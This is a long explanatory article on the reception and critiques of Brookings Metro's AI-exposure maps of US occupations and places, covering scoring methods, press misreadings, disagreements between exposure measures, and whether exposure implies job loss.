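# Reception and critiques of Brookings Metro's maps of AI exposure in the US labour market

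## What did Brookings Metro report, and how did the press present it?

Brookings Metro, part of the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington, studies American cities and regions. Since 2019 it has published estimates of which US workers and places artificial intelligence (AI) is most likely to affect, usually as rankings of occupations and maps of states, counties and metropolitan areas. Its best-known finding is that well-paid, well-educated office workers, and the cities where they cluster, are the most exposed to AI.

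In this research, "exposure" means an estimate of how far AI could affect an occupation's tasks, whether by helping the worker or by replacing the work. A worker in a highly exposed occupation could therefore get a pay rise or lose their job. Researchers usually start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists the tasks and abilities that each one involves. They score each task and combine the scores into one for the occupation.

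### Four reports and a map that turned over

The first Brookings map showed the opposite of the famous result. *Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, January 2019) used estimates from the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, of the share of each occupation's tasks that existing technology could take over by 2030 or in the decades after. The estimates combined robots, ordinary software and AI. The report classed jobs as "high exposure" if technology could take over more than 70% of their tasks, which applied to 36 million jobs, about a quarter of US employment. Low-wage work was the most exposed. The average share of tasks was 55% for jobs that require less than a bachelor's degree and 24% for jobs that require one. Small places were also more exposed, with an average of 48% in metropolitan areas with fewer than 250,000 people and as much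 as 55% in small industrial ones such as Kokomo, Indiana, compared with 40% in San Jose and 39% in Washington.

Ten months later, the same three authors examined AI alone in *What jobs are affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim 2019). The report used scores that Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had built from the overlap between the wording of AI patents and of job tasks. This time exposure rose with pay, peaking around the 90th percentile of wages. Market research analysts, sales managers and programmers scored far above average, and restaurant cooks far below. The report placed 18% of employment (25 million jobs) in the high-exposure tier, 34% in the middle tier and 48% in the low tier. San Jose, which the January report had placed among the safest large metropolitan areas, was the most exposed.

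The white-collar summary leaves out much of what Brookings Metro found. Farming, fishing and forestry had the highest score of any occupational group, and production workers scored higher than business and financial staff. Office and administrative support scored slightly below the national average. Indiana, Kentucky and Michigan had the highest scores among the states. Bakersfield, a Californian farming and logistics hub, ranked second among the large metropolitan areas, while New York was slightly below the national average.

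The 18% also deserves less weight than it usually gets. To set the boundaries between tiers, Brookings Metro found the percentiles at which McKinsey's automation figures crossed 30% and 70%, then applied those percentiles to Webb's scores. The size of the high tier therefore comes from a study of different technologies. Brookings Metro calls such cut-offs "quite arbitrary" in an endnote, yet in the main text it concludes from the tiers that the coming disruption looks "relatively confined", which borrowed cut-offs cannot support.

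After ChatGPT arrived, Brookings changed its data again. In *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues (2024) used ratings from OpenAI of which tasks a large language model could speed up by half or more. They found that over 30% of workers could see at least half of their occupation's tasks affected, and about 85% at least a tenth. Exposure still mostly rose with pay, but clerical work was now in the exposed group, and women were more exposed than men. In November 2019, men had scored 0.22 and women −0.06 on Webb's scale. Under the 2024 ratings, 36% of women and 25% of men worked in occupations where at least half the tasks could be affected.

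In February 2025, Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* mapped the OpenAI ratings across the US. The exposure rate was 43% in San Jose and 31% in Las Vegas. New York, which was below average in 2019, was now among the most exposed cities. The overall rate was 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% outside them. That gap is modest, given that Brookings described the finding as the "exact opposite" of earlier automation.

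### How a place gets its score

None of these maps records AI at work in a particular city. The researchers give each occupation one national score, multiply it by that occupation's share of local employment, and add up the results:

place score = sum over occupations of (share of local jobs × occupation's score)

In an imaginary town, a quarter of the workers are computer programmers, whom the November 2019 report scores at 1.96, and the rest are restaurant cooks, whom it scores at −1.37. The town's score is 0.25 × 1.96 + 0.75 × (−1.37), or about −0.54. If programmers replaced some of the cooks, the score would rise, even if nobody in town had ever used AI.

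Two places with the same mix of occupations therefore receive the same score, even if their employers behave differently. Muro and colleagues acknowledged in January 2019 that their figures "do not account for local adoption differences". Averaging also narrows the range of scores. The occupations that the November report lists as examples range from −1.37 to 3.03, but the 100 largest metropolitan areas range only from −0.24 in McAllen, Texas, to 0.20 in San Jose, because every large city has both cooks and programmers.

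### From exposure to "wiped out"

News coverage presented the January 2019 findings to many readers as a story about lost jobs and Donald Trump's voters. Reuters' *'AI' to hit hardest in U.S. heartland and among less-skilled* opened with Midwestern states that had been "pivotal" to his election, but later explained that automation could also raise productivity and help create jobs. Sherman's *A.I. and Automation Will Hit Low-Skill Jobs and Trump Swing States Hardest* (Fortune, 2019) described "a big threat to a quarter of U.S. workers". Axios' *Automation is set to hit the heartland the hardest* (2019) made the strongest claim, that a quarter of all US jobs had a high chance of "being wiped out by automation".

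The Axios line is wrong about the study. Muro and colleagues called their estimates an upper bound, "perhaps even an extreme one", and wrote that the figures describe "what is possible—not what is likely". They also insisted that machines replace tasks, not whole jobs. But they used "risk" and "exposure" almost interchangeably, and their summary labels the top tier "high risk", which made the misreading easier.

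Press coverage also made the regional contrast look larger. On average, 47% of current tasks were automatable in the heartland states and 45% elsewhere. Reuters and Axios instead reported the share of jobs above the 70% threshold. Axios put that share at 29% in Indiana and 20% in New York, whereas the average share of automatable tasks was 48.7% and 42.4% respectively. Both statistics are legitimate, but the one Reuters and Axios used depends on a threshold that the authors described as "mostly arbitrary".

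Headlines did not reliably reflect what reporters wrote. In 2019 the Pennsylvania site TribLive ran an Associated Press story under a headline that began *Chefs and truck drivers beware* and went on to describe robots as "coming for your jobs". The Christian Science Monitor ran the same story as *As AI advances in multiple industries, workers need new job skills*. The article itself was fairly sober, and the agency reported that most workers would adapt without being displaced. Its sharpest lines came from Mark Muro, the lead author at Brookings, who said that people in the most exposed jobs would have to "upskill, reskill or change jobs fast" and that restaurants would manage with "significantly reduced workforces".

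In November the press kept the same tone but described a different group as threatened. *Watch Out Finance, Business, Tech Workers. Artificial Intelligence Is Coming* (Kearns, 2019), a Bloomberg story republished by Insurance Journal, began with AI "coming for America's high-paid professions". (Financial Advisor magazine ran the same text under a milder headline, so the "Watch Out" may not be Bloomberg's.) Anyone who read only the headlines that year would have thought that the same think tank had first said AI would hit the less-skilled hardest, and then that it threatened professionals. The two studies had measured different things, but the Reuters headline obscured this by using "AI" for the January study, which covered automation of every kind.

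Axios' *AI is coming for white-collar workers* said the change would come in "superstar coastal cities". That matched the results for San Jose and Seattle, but Boston scored 0.01, Los Angeles −0.03 and New York −0.05. Axios also listed radiologists among those who might find their roles "drastically diminished". Brookings had used radiology to make nearly the opposite point, arguing that image recognition touches two of the 29 tasks that O\*NET lists for the job and that the number of radiologists might even rise. The version that ran in Asia, in The Star of Malaysia and as South China Morning Post's *Men and better-paid white-collar workers' jobs more likely to be affected*, was closer to the source. It reported that AI was "likely to most affect" better-paid and better-educated workers, without saying whether the effect would be good or bad.

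Brookings is partly to blame for the gloomier versions. Muro and colleagues write that exposure implies some impact, "whether positive or negative", but in the next two sentences they report from Webb's modelling that AI's inroads "are projected to negatively impact higher-skill occupations". Kearns quoted that passage, including the caveat, in his third paragraph. Muro and colleagues later repeat that they cannot tell what kind of impact will follow, but add in brackets that Webb's work recalls earlier technologies "to suggest likely job losses". Bloomberg's opening line fairly reflected the negative half of what they had written. The infographic that went with the report, Brookings' *What jobs are affected by AI?* (2019), lists men, prime-age workers, and white and Asian American workers as those "most vulnerable to AI". After co-author Robert Maxim spoke to Inverse, the magazine reported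 that AI will displace jobs in law, finance and technology.

### Clerical workers, big cities and the word "risk"

Coverage of the later reports was generally calmer, but the confusion persisted. In 2024 Work Shift, a news site about education and employment, opened its story with the 19 million workers, mostly women, in office and administrative jobs. It distinguished exposure from automation and told readers that Kinder and colleagues "can't predict what's going to happen". Yet it also reported that bookkeepers and legal secretaries were much more likely "to see their roles fully automated". Kinder's team, however, had applied the label "more likely to automate" to tasks, based on what a model could technically do without human oversight, and had warned that exposure "doesn't necessarily mean the job will be lost".

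In June 2026 Quartz was still reporting Brookings Metro's headline figure, that generative AI could reshape "half the workload for nearly a third of the workforce". This is close to the original wording, but readers could easily take it to mean that half the work would disappear. A task counts as exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes. If a worker's tasks all take equally long, exactly half are exposed, and each exposed task then takes half the time, the worker saves a quarter of the working week.

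Route Fifty covered the 2025 brief as a story about big cities. Its article for state and local officials, *'Not your parents' automation'*, began with closed mines and steel mills and explained "exposed" as meaning that AI might change or eliminate a job. That definition leaves out the possibility that a job stays the same but pays better because the worker produces more. But Muro said cities might see benefits as well as disruption, and that "both things can happen, including in the same place".

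In *AI and American Dynamism*, Orrell (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compared the 2025 brief with the January 2019 report and saw a shift from "risk" to "exposure" or "involvement". He took this to mean that jobs which incorporate AI are not necessarily more likely to vanish. He reads the word correctly, but his chronology is incomplete. The January report already used "exposure" beside "risk", and the November 2019 report, which he does not mention, used "exposure" in its subtitle. The November report had also reversed the pattern on the earlier map three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot be what first changed it, contrary to what Orrell suggests.

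By 2026 Brookings was warning at the outset that exposure measures "are not predictions of job displacement". The warning appears in the first paragraph of *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which examines which exposed workers could best manage a change of job. Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* nevertheless described 37.1 million people as "highly exposed to AI and so risk job loss", and Gizmodo's *Workers Most at Risk of Being Hit by AI Layoffs Are Well-Positioned* defined high exposure as AI's potential to displace the worker. The 37.1 million are the workers in the top quarter of occupational exposure, so the figure depends on where the researchers set the cutoff and would be about as large if AI were half as capable. The reporters' reading is partly understandable, though,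 because the study's own title refers to "job displacement".

### "Five times as exposed"

The most quotable number from November 2019 is meaningless. Brookings' *What jobs are affected by AI?*, the web page that summarised the report, described workers with bachelor's degrees as "more than five times as exposed to AI" as those with only a high-school education, and workers with graduate or professional degrees as almost four times as exposed. Lewis Silkin's *What jobs are affected by AI?* (2019), a law firm's digest, repeated both claims. HR Dive, a trade publication, rounded them to five and four, and Kearns reported the "almost four times" figure for Bloomberg.

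The ratios come from dividing one standardized score by another, 0.21 for a bachelor's degree by 0.04 for high school in one case and 0.15 by 0.04 in the other. Researchers standardize scores by rescaling them so that the average is zero and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Dividing scores only makes sense if zero means no exposure to AI, but zero on this scale marks the average job.

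The same arithmetic gives absurd results for other groups. Workers who did not finish high school score 0.00, which would make graduates infinitely more exposed than those workers. Men, at 0.22, would be about minus four times as exposed as women, at −0.06. The ratio also depends on the scale. If the scores were converted to the scale of an IQ test, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the two groups in the "five times" comparison would score 103.2 and 100.6, a difference of under 3%, even though nothing about the jobs had changed.

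The gap of 0.17 standard deviations stays the same under any such change of scale. It is a real difference in the direction Brookings reported, but it is small compared with the differences between individual occupations. Brookings itself explains on the same web page that scores show exposure above or below that of the average job. The January 2019 comparison, 55% of tasks against 24%, does not have this flaw, because zero per cent there means no automatable tasks.

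### What 43% of San Jose means

Brookings describes its February 2025 figures in two different ways. The text of the brief presents San Jose's 43% and Las Vegas's 31% as the share of local workers who could have at least half of their tasks changed by generative AI. Calculating that share would mean counting the workers in occupations that meet this threshold and dividing by all workers. But the method note at the foot of the page says the researchers multiplied each occupation's average exposure rating by local employment and added up the results. This produces an average rating, even though the note calls it a "share of exposed jobs".

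A county's average exposure can differ widely from its share of workers with more than half of their tasks affected. If half the workers in a county hold jobs rated 0.6 and the other half hold jobs rated 0.2, the average is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40%, and the share is 50%. If every job were rated 0.4, the average would still be 40%, but the share would be zero.

The note supports reading the figures as averages, and so does a comparison with the previous report. Kinder and colleagues' 36% of women and 25% of men come to about 30% of all workers. If the 2025 figures counted the same thing, the local rates should average out near 30%. But Brookings gives 30% for non-metropolitan areas and 35% for metropolitan ones, where most Americans work, so the national figure is well above 30%. The San Jose figure more likely means that language models could substantially speed up roughly 43% of the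 tasks in the average job there. San Jose probably outranks Las Vegas on either measure, but the published figures don't show how many workers in either city have half their tasks exposed.

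## Why do exposure measures disagree about who is most exposed?

Exposure measures disagree mainly because they measure different things. Some researchers ask whether computers could take over a whole job, while others ask how closely a job's tasks resemble AI patents or how much time a language model could save. Brookings Metro has used several of these approaches since 2019, and its results changed with the approach. Even under a single definition, the scores depend on who or what does the rating.

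### Four ways to score an occupation

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University produced the best-known estimate of automation risk in *The future of employment* (2017). Machine-learning experts labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict those labels from O\*NET ratings of obstacles to automation, such as a job's need for persuasion, originality or finger dexterity. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations above 0.7 counted as high risk and held 47% of US jobs.

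Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things, and that many "high-risk" jobs include tasks that are hard to automate. They used the tasks that individual workers reported in a survey. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, put the share of high-risk jobs under this approach at 9% to 14% across OECD countries. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) applies the same idea to language models by scoring each worker's self-reported tasks.

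Gupta and Kumar think AI agents weaken the objection. Task-based estimates assume that a person stays to coordinate whatever the machine can't do, but an agent that plans and checks its own work might take over the coordination too. Whether employers would then cut the job depends on how firms reorganise, which neither approach measures.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built their AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) from human abilities. They took ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, and asked people recruited online how closely each one related to each of the 52 abilities in O\*NET, which range from written comprehension to physical strength. Adding up the answers gives each ability an exposure score. An occupation's score is a weighted average:

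AIOE = sum over abilities of (ability's exposure × its weight in the occupation) ÷ sum of the weights

The weight reflects how important the ability is to the job and how much of it the job requires. Work that relies on reading and reasoning therefore scores higher than work that relies on strength.

Michael Webb used patents as a sign of what inventors expected AI to do. As Brookings explained in November 2019, he selected 16,400 patents with terms such as "neural network" in the title or abstract and used an algorithm to extract 8,000 verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease". He then extracted pairs from O\*NET's task descriptions. The task "Interpret tests to diagnose patients' condition", for example, yields "interpret test" and "diagnose condition". An occupation scores high if its tasks contain pairs that are common in AI patents, with more weight on frequent and important tasks.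 Of the 769 occupations, 740 had at least one match, so a match by itself does little to distinguish one occupation's exposure from another's.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the ratings that Brookings adopted in 2024 in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Human annotators and OpenAI's model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. They chose among four labels:

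- **E0:** the model could not save that much time.
- **E1:** the model could do so on its own.
- **E2:** the model would need additional software.
- **E3:** the model would need to process images.

The middle version of the score, called beta, counts E1 tasks in full and E2 and E3 tasks at half:

beta = share of tasks rated E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks rated E2 or E3

If a job has ten equally important tasks, two rated E1, four E2 and four E0, its beta is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4. The score would be 0.2 if E2 tasks had a weight of 0 instead of 0.5, and 0.6 if they had a weight of 1.

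*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) calculates how many US workers hold jobs that score above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings, using three different weights for tasks that need more than the basic model. The total is 5.5 million workers (roughly 4%) if those tasks count for nothing, 36.2 million (28%) if they count at half, and 74.1 million (57%) if they count in full. No data can settle which weight is right, because that depends on how much credit to give to software that doesn't exist yet. Kinder and colleagues counted those tasks at half, so their finding that over 30% of workers could see half their tasks affected depends on that weight.

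The four measures lead to different conclusions about well-paid work:

| Measure | What earns a high score | Who or what judges | Well-paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Computers could take over the whole job | Experts for 70 occupations, a classifier for the rest | Mostly low risk |
| AIOE | The job uses abilities that AI applications resemble | People recruited online | Mostly high exposure |
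| Webb | The job's tasks share wording with AI patents | A text-matching algorithm | High exposure, with a peak near the 90th percentile of pay |
| Eloundou | A language model could halve the time for many tasks | Human annotators and GPT-4 | High exposure, with a dip at the very top |

The research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) describes the same split between older measures of computerisation, which rate routine and lower-paid work as most exposed, and newer AI measures, which rate analytical and managerial jobs as most exposed. Frey and Osborne's result doesn't contradict the other three, because Frey and Osborne studied automation of every kind.

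### How the measure changed Brookings' results

Brookings' results for clerical workers and women reversed when it replaced Webb's scores with the Eloundou scores. Office and administrative support scored −0.34 in 2019, below the average job, but was among the most exposed groups in 2024. Men were more exposed than women in 2019 but less exposed in 2024.

Much of men's higher exposure in 2019 came from manual and industrial work. Brookings' figures imply that men held about 97% of construction and extraction jobs, 96% of installation and repair jobs and 72% of production jobs, and Webb's method scored all three groups above average. Women held about 71% of office support jobs, 73% of education jobs and 87% of healthcare support jobs, all of which scored below average. The Eloundou scores ranked office work higher and put blue-collar work at the bottom, and both changes raised women's exposure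 relative to men's.

The list of exposed cities changed in much the same way. In 2019 the ten most exposed large metropolitan areas included Bakersfield (0.19), Greenville in South Carolina (0.14) and Detroit (0.10), where farming or manufacturing pushed up the score. In February 2025, Brookings' *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts will likely differ* instead listed San Francisco, New York and Washington among the most exposed, and the industrial cities of Toledo and Fort Wayne as far less exposed. San Jose was near the top both times because it specialises in computer work, which scores high under either method, and Las Vegas was near the bottom because it specialises in restaurant work, which scores low.

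### New technology or a new definition?

The reversal partly reflects real progress in AI. The most common verbs in Webb's AI patents were "recognize", "predict", "detect", "identify", "determine", "control", "generate" and "classify". Tasks such as writing a letter or summarising a document would have matched few of them. By 2024 language models could do both, so it makes sense that clerical work became more exposed.

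Much of the fall in exposure for factory and farm work comes from a narrower definition of AI. In Webb's patents, the nouns that went with "control" included engines, robots and turbines, so jobs with machinery could score high. Eloundou and colleagues asked only about language models and software built on them. Progress in AI can't explain the fall, because AI did not get worse at spotting faulty garments on a production line, one of Brookings' examples in 2019.

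The AIOE supports this explanation because it was published in 2021, before ChatGPT. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) compares it with the Eloundou scores across 754 occupations and finds that both tend to be lower in jobs with more hazards, outdoor work and repetition. If Brookings had used a measure like the AIOE in 2019, manual work would probably have looked less exposed from the start. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) concludes that the AIOE and the Eloundou scores largely capture how cognitive a job is, while Webb's scores do not. Rai doesn't take this as proof that Webb's scores are better, since nobody has established whether patent wording measures exposure properly either.

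Researchers would have to apply Webb's method to recent patents, or the Eloundou rubric to the AI of 2019, to separate the two causes cleanly. The Brookings reports show that clerical workers and women score higher on a measure of language models than on a measure of AI patents. Neither report makes the comparison needed to show how much these groups' exposure rose over five years.

Other findings on gender depend just as much on the measure. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) also found in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* that US women tend to work in more exposed occupations than men. The OECD, however, reports that men and women face roughly the same exposure overall, and that women are underrepresented in the most exposed occupations. Its comparison covers 22 countries, so it differs in its mix of jobs as well as its method.

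### Where the scores agree

Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro compared exposure scores from a decade of research in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2025). Many of the scores correlate only weakly, and some correlate negatively, so that jobs which rank high on one tend to rank low on another. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group Cohere Labs, no single score predicted unemployment risk well. A weighted combination explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations and added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region could explain. It would not have helped so much if all the scores contained the same information.

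The weak correlations are less surprising given that the comparison included Frey and Osborne's measure of general automation alongside measures of AI. The AI measures agree more with each other, especially on pay. The AIOE, the Webb scores and the Eloundou scores all rate well-paid analytical work as more exposed than low-paid service work. But their agreement is not independent confirmation, because all three use O\*NET's job descriptions, and any distortion in those descriptions affects all of them.

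A study's conclusion can hold even when exposure scores disagree. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that Eckhardt and Goldschlag's (2025) broad conclusions about unemployment mostly held when they repeated their analysis with different exposure measures.

### What happens when the rater changes

Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4 as one of their raters, and another model might have given different answers. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and O\*NET tasks to newer models. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between raters fell as low as 57%.

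Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article about the study, lists the four raters as the original GPT-4, ChatGPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Depending on the rater, AI could affect 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks, and 3% to 51% of occupations were at "high risk". Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. The models also disagreed about chief executives and advertising managers. Yin said the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other".

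Her own column, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), instead describes 14% and 51% as shares of occupations with "high direct exposure". The Northwestern version fits the published study better, since 51 divided by 14 matches the study's 3.6-fold difference in average exposure. The word "direct" suggests that the figures cover only what a model can do without extra software. Brookings used the beta score, which gives half credit to tasks that need such software, so the 3.6-fold difference may not apply to its numbers.

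The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that the lowest estimate came from Gemini and the highest from Claude, both newer models. AI's improvement since 2023 therefore doesn't fully explain the spread. If it did, models of the same generation should have given similar answers.

The choice of rater can also change what researchers conclude about jobs. When Yin and colleagues related exposure to employment in US counties, one set of ratings gave a statistically significant negative effect and another gave a positive effect that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Yin overstates the second result in her column when she writes that one model predicted employment losses and another predicted gains.

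Even a single model can give inconsistent ratings. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and over 20% of the labels changed. When they also supplied news articles and research abstracts about what AI could do, along with details of the workplace, fewer than 1.6% changed. The extra material makes the ratings more repeatable, but a model given the same optimistic news stories each time could be consistently wrong.

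### Can a score from 2023 still rank jobs?

Lund and colleagues accept the Eloundou scores as a real contribution but argue that policy researchers now use them for questions beyond their scope. The scores describe what a model from early 2023 could do on the separate tasks that make up American jobs. Eloundou and colleagues stated these limits, but later users do not always repeat them. Some also rely on the scores indirectly. Lund and colleagues trace a 2026 study of career pathways by Heck, Muro and others back to the 2023 scores through earlier work by Manning and colleagues.

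To show how outdated the exposure scores are, Lund and colleagues report that the best models now score 26% higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. This percentage has the same flaw as Brookings' "five times as exposed", because the index has no natural zero. The exposure scores are still outdated, since today's models can carry out long tasks that GPT-4 could not.

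Brookings has been fairly open about these limits. Kinder and colleagues warned that the data did not account for later models such as "ChatGPT-5 or 6". To show what a list of tasks can miss, they gave the example of fashion models, who score low because AI can't "wear costumes" or "pose as directed", even though a retailer could replace the whole photo shoot with generated images. The 2025 brief says less about the age of the data, only that OpenAI supplied them "over a year ago". The objection about American job descriptions matters little for maps of the United States.

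The main reply to Lund and colleagues is that an old score can still rank occupations usefully. Yin herself calls exposure scores "useful indicators" and wants researchers to publish a range instead of a single number. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes the scores as "conjecture" but also as useful approximations while better data are lacking.

The index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* is the best evidence for this reply. Mouchel and colleagues used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to rate all 18,796 O\*NET tasks under a rubric updated for current AI agents. One version of the index also adjusts the ratings to fit data on how people use Claude. Across 923 occupations, its rank correlation with the 2023 scores was 0.91, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Well-paid workers were still far more exposed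 than low-paid ones.

Some of that agreement arises because a task counts as exposed in the Claude data only if it was already rated as exposed in 2023, so fitting the new index to those data pulls it towards the old one. Despite the high overall correlation, the scores for some jobs changed a lot. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Office and administrative support, the group that most worried Kinder and colleagues, had one of the largest falls.

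A correlation of 0.91 is hard to reconcile with Yin's remark that rankings barely correlate. The most likely explanation is that the two teams counted different tasks. Mouchel and colleagues found the 0.91 correlation when they gave half credit to tasks that need extra software or image processing. When they counted only tasks a model can do directly, the correlation fell to 0.54. The ranking of occupations in Brookings' 2024 report is therefore probably more robust than Yin's results suggest, because Kinder and colleagues also gave half credit.

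The number of exposed workers varies much more. With half credit throughout, the new index puts 30 million to 69 million US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, depending on whether the models receive background evidence and whether the researchers adjust the ratings to fit how people use Claude.

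## Does high exposure mean that jobs will be lost?

High exposure does not necessarily mean that jobs will be lost, because the number of workers an employer wants also depends on prices, customers and what else those workers can do. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), the working paper behind Brookings' January 2026 study, describes exposure as at best "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for displacement.

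In a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, a new technology changes the demand for labour in three ways. Machines take over some tasks, so firms need fewer people. Production gets cheaper, so customers may buy more and firms may need more people. New tasks also appear that people do better than machines. Brookings notes in its review of the research that new occupations added to employment in earlier waves of technology, particularly when the technology helped workers instead of automating their work. Exposure scores don't account for new tasks or extra sales. A task can also count as exposed whether AI does it alone or helps a worker do it faster, so the scores don't measure replacement alone.

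### How cheaper output can create jobs

If AI halves the time needed for half of a job's tasks, and all the tasks used to take equally long, the labour needed per unit of output falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75. If sales stayed the same, the employer would need a quarter fewer workers.

If the price also falls by a quarter, though, customers will probably buy more. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. If e is the same at every price, sales are multiplied by 0.75^(−e), and employment becomes:

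employment = 0.75 × 0.75^(−e) = 0.75^(1 − e)

The middle column of this table gives the results.

| Elasticity of demand | Employment if the price falls by 25% | Employment if the price falls by 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −13% | −20% |
| 1 | no change | −14% |
| 2 | +33% | −2% |

The job is equally exposed in every row, but employment can fall by an eighth or rise by a third. The calculation assumes that labour is the firm's only cost, that the AI is free, and that the firm passes on the whole saving to customers. It also assumes that wages, working hours and quality stay the same.

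In the right-hand column, labour makes up only half of the firm's costs, so a 25% saving on labour cuts the price by 12.5%. Employment then falls slightly even at a demand elasticity of 2, and rises only if the elasticity is above about 2.2. The argument that cheaper output raises demand is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, at least for people in the exposed job.

None of the exposure scores that Brookings has mapped includes an elasticity or labour's share of costs, so people can accept the same map and still disagree about jobs. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil sorts the main views on AI job disruption into three groups by their core assumptions. The unknowns Tawil lists include the price of AI models and the ability of firms and workers to adapt.

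### Two of a radiologist's 29 tasks

In November 2019, Brookings gave the example of radiologists, noting that image recognition could be applied to only two of their 29 tasks. If all 29 tasks took equally long and AI halved the time for those two, a radiologist would save about 3% of the working day.

But a list of tasks doesn't show how much time each one takes. Interpreting images is central to radiology, and if it took up half the day, the same AI would save 25% of it, as in the example above. The count of two in 29 is therefore weak evidence that radiologists' jobs are safe. Their numbers could still grow, as Brookings suggested, if faster and cheaper readings led doctors to order many more scans.

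### Which tasks AI takes over

The economist Dimitris Papanikolaou (2025) made a related objection in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, which responds to an early draft of Manning and Aguirre's paper. He argues that the spread of exposure across a job's tasks matters as well as the average. Automatic telephone switching replaced nearly everything operators did, and demand for them collapsed. A tool that files expense reports for economists takes over one narrow task and leaves them more time for research. In a model he built with Menaka Hampole and others, demand for workers falls as average exposure rises, but it falls less, or even grows, if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks.

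Jobs that differ in this way can have the same Eloundou score. A job scores 0.5 if a language model can speed up half its tasks on its own and none of the others. A job also scores 0.5 if the model could speed up every task, but only with extra software. Once that software exists, workers in the second kind of job have no unaffected tasks to move into.

David Autor and Neil Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) considers how much expertise the automated tasks require. If automation removes the easy parts of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the difficult parts, more people can do the job and pay falls. Autor and Thompson measured changes in the expertise that US occupations required over four decades. They found that wages rose and employment fell where automation had removed inexpert tasks, and the reverse where it had removed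 expert ones. The questions of whether AI will destroy a job and whether it will hurt the people in it can therefore have different answers.

Growing demand doesn't protect everyone already in the job either. Papanikolaou describes a study he wrote with Leonid Kogan and others on US workers' earnings between 1980 and 2010. The study found that technologies that raised demand for an occupation increased the pay of new entrants but modestly reduced the earnings of existing workers. Older workers and those with relatively high pay for their occupation lost the most, probably because the new technology made some of their skills obsolete. So even a reliable measure of complementarity, where AI makes workers more productive or valuable, would not show which individuals gain.

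### Can a score separate help from harm?

The best-known attempt to account for complementarity is *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, by Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023) at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They adjusted the AIOE, the index based on human abilities, for each occupation's potential for complementarity, then applied the original and adjusted versions to data on workers in six countries.

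The complementarity score comes from O\*NET's descriptions of working conditions and required training. Slides from the IMF (2024) group the ingredients into six categories:

- face-to-face communication and public speaking
- responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health
- outdoor work and physical closeness to others
- the consequences of mistakes, and how freely and often the worker makes decisions
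- how automated and how structured the work is
- education, training and skills

Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed under the AIOE. The IMF expects AI to help judges, because laws and social norms protect them from replacement. It sees a higher risk of displacement for clerical workers, who have little such protection.

Melina (2024), presenting the IMF's results at Brookings, reported that about 40% of workers worldwide and 60% in advanced economies are in high-exposure occupations. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* reports that around half of exposed workers are in high-complementarity roles on the IMF's measure. If the measure is right, treating all exposed workers as threatened roughly doubles the number who are.

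That is a big assumption. The IMF's diagram divides high from low complementarity at the median, so some jobs will always be classed as high-complementarity, however capable AI becomes. The IMF's researchers also had to judge which working conditions make AI more likely to help workers. Several of those conditions reflect how protected a job is more than how well AI complements it. For example, a law that requires a human judge keeps the judge employed without making her more productive.

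Jobs may also lose their protection if courts, patients or customers who now insist on a person change their minds as AI agents become able to handle whole assignments. A score based on today's working conditions would not reflect that change. The UK assessment adds that researchers have not extensively checked exposure indices against real outcomes.

Exposure scores are also least stable for some of the jobs where complementarity matters most. Lund and colleagues report that the AI models' scores in Yin's study differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. The IMF counts responsibility and physical presence among the signs of complementarity.

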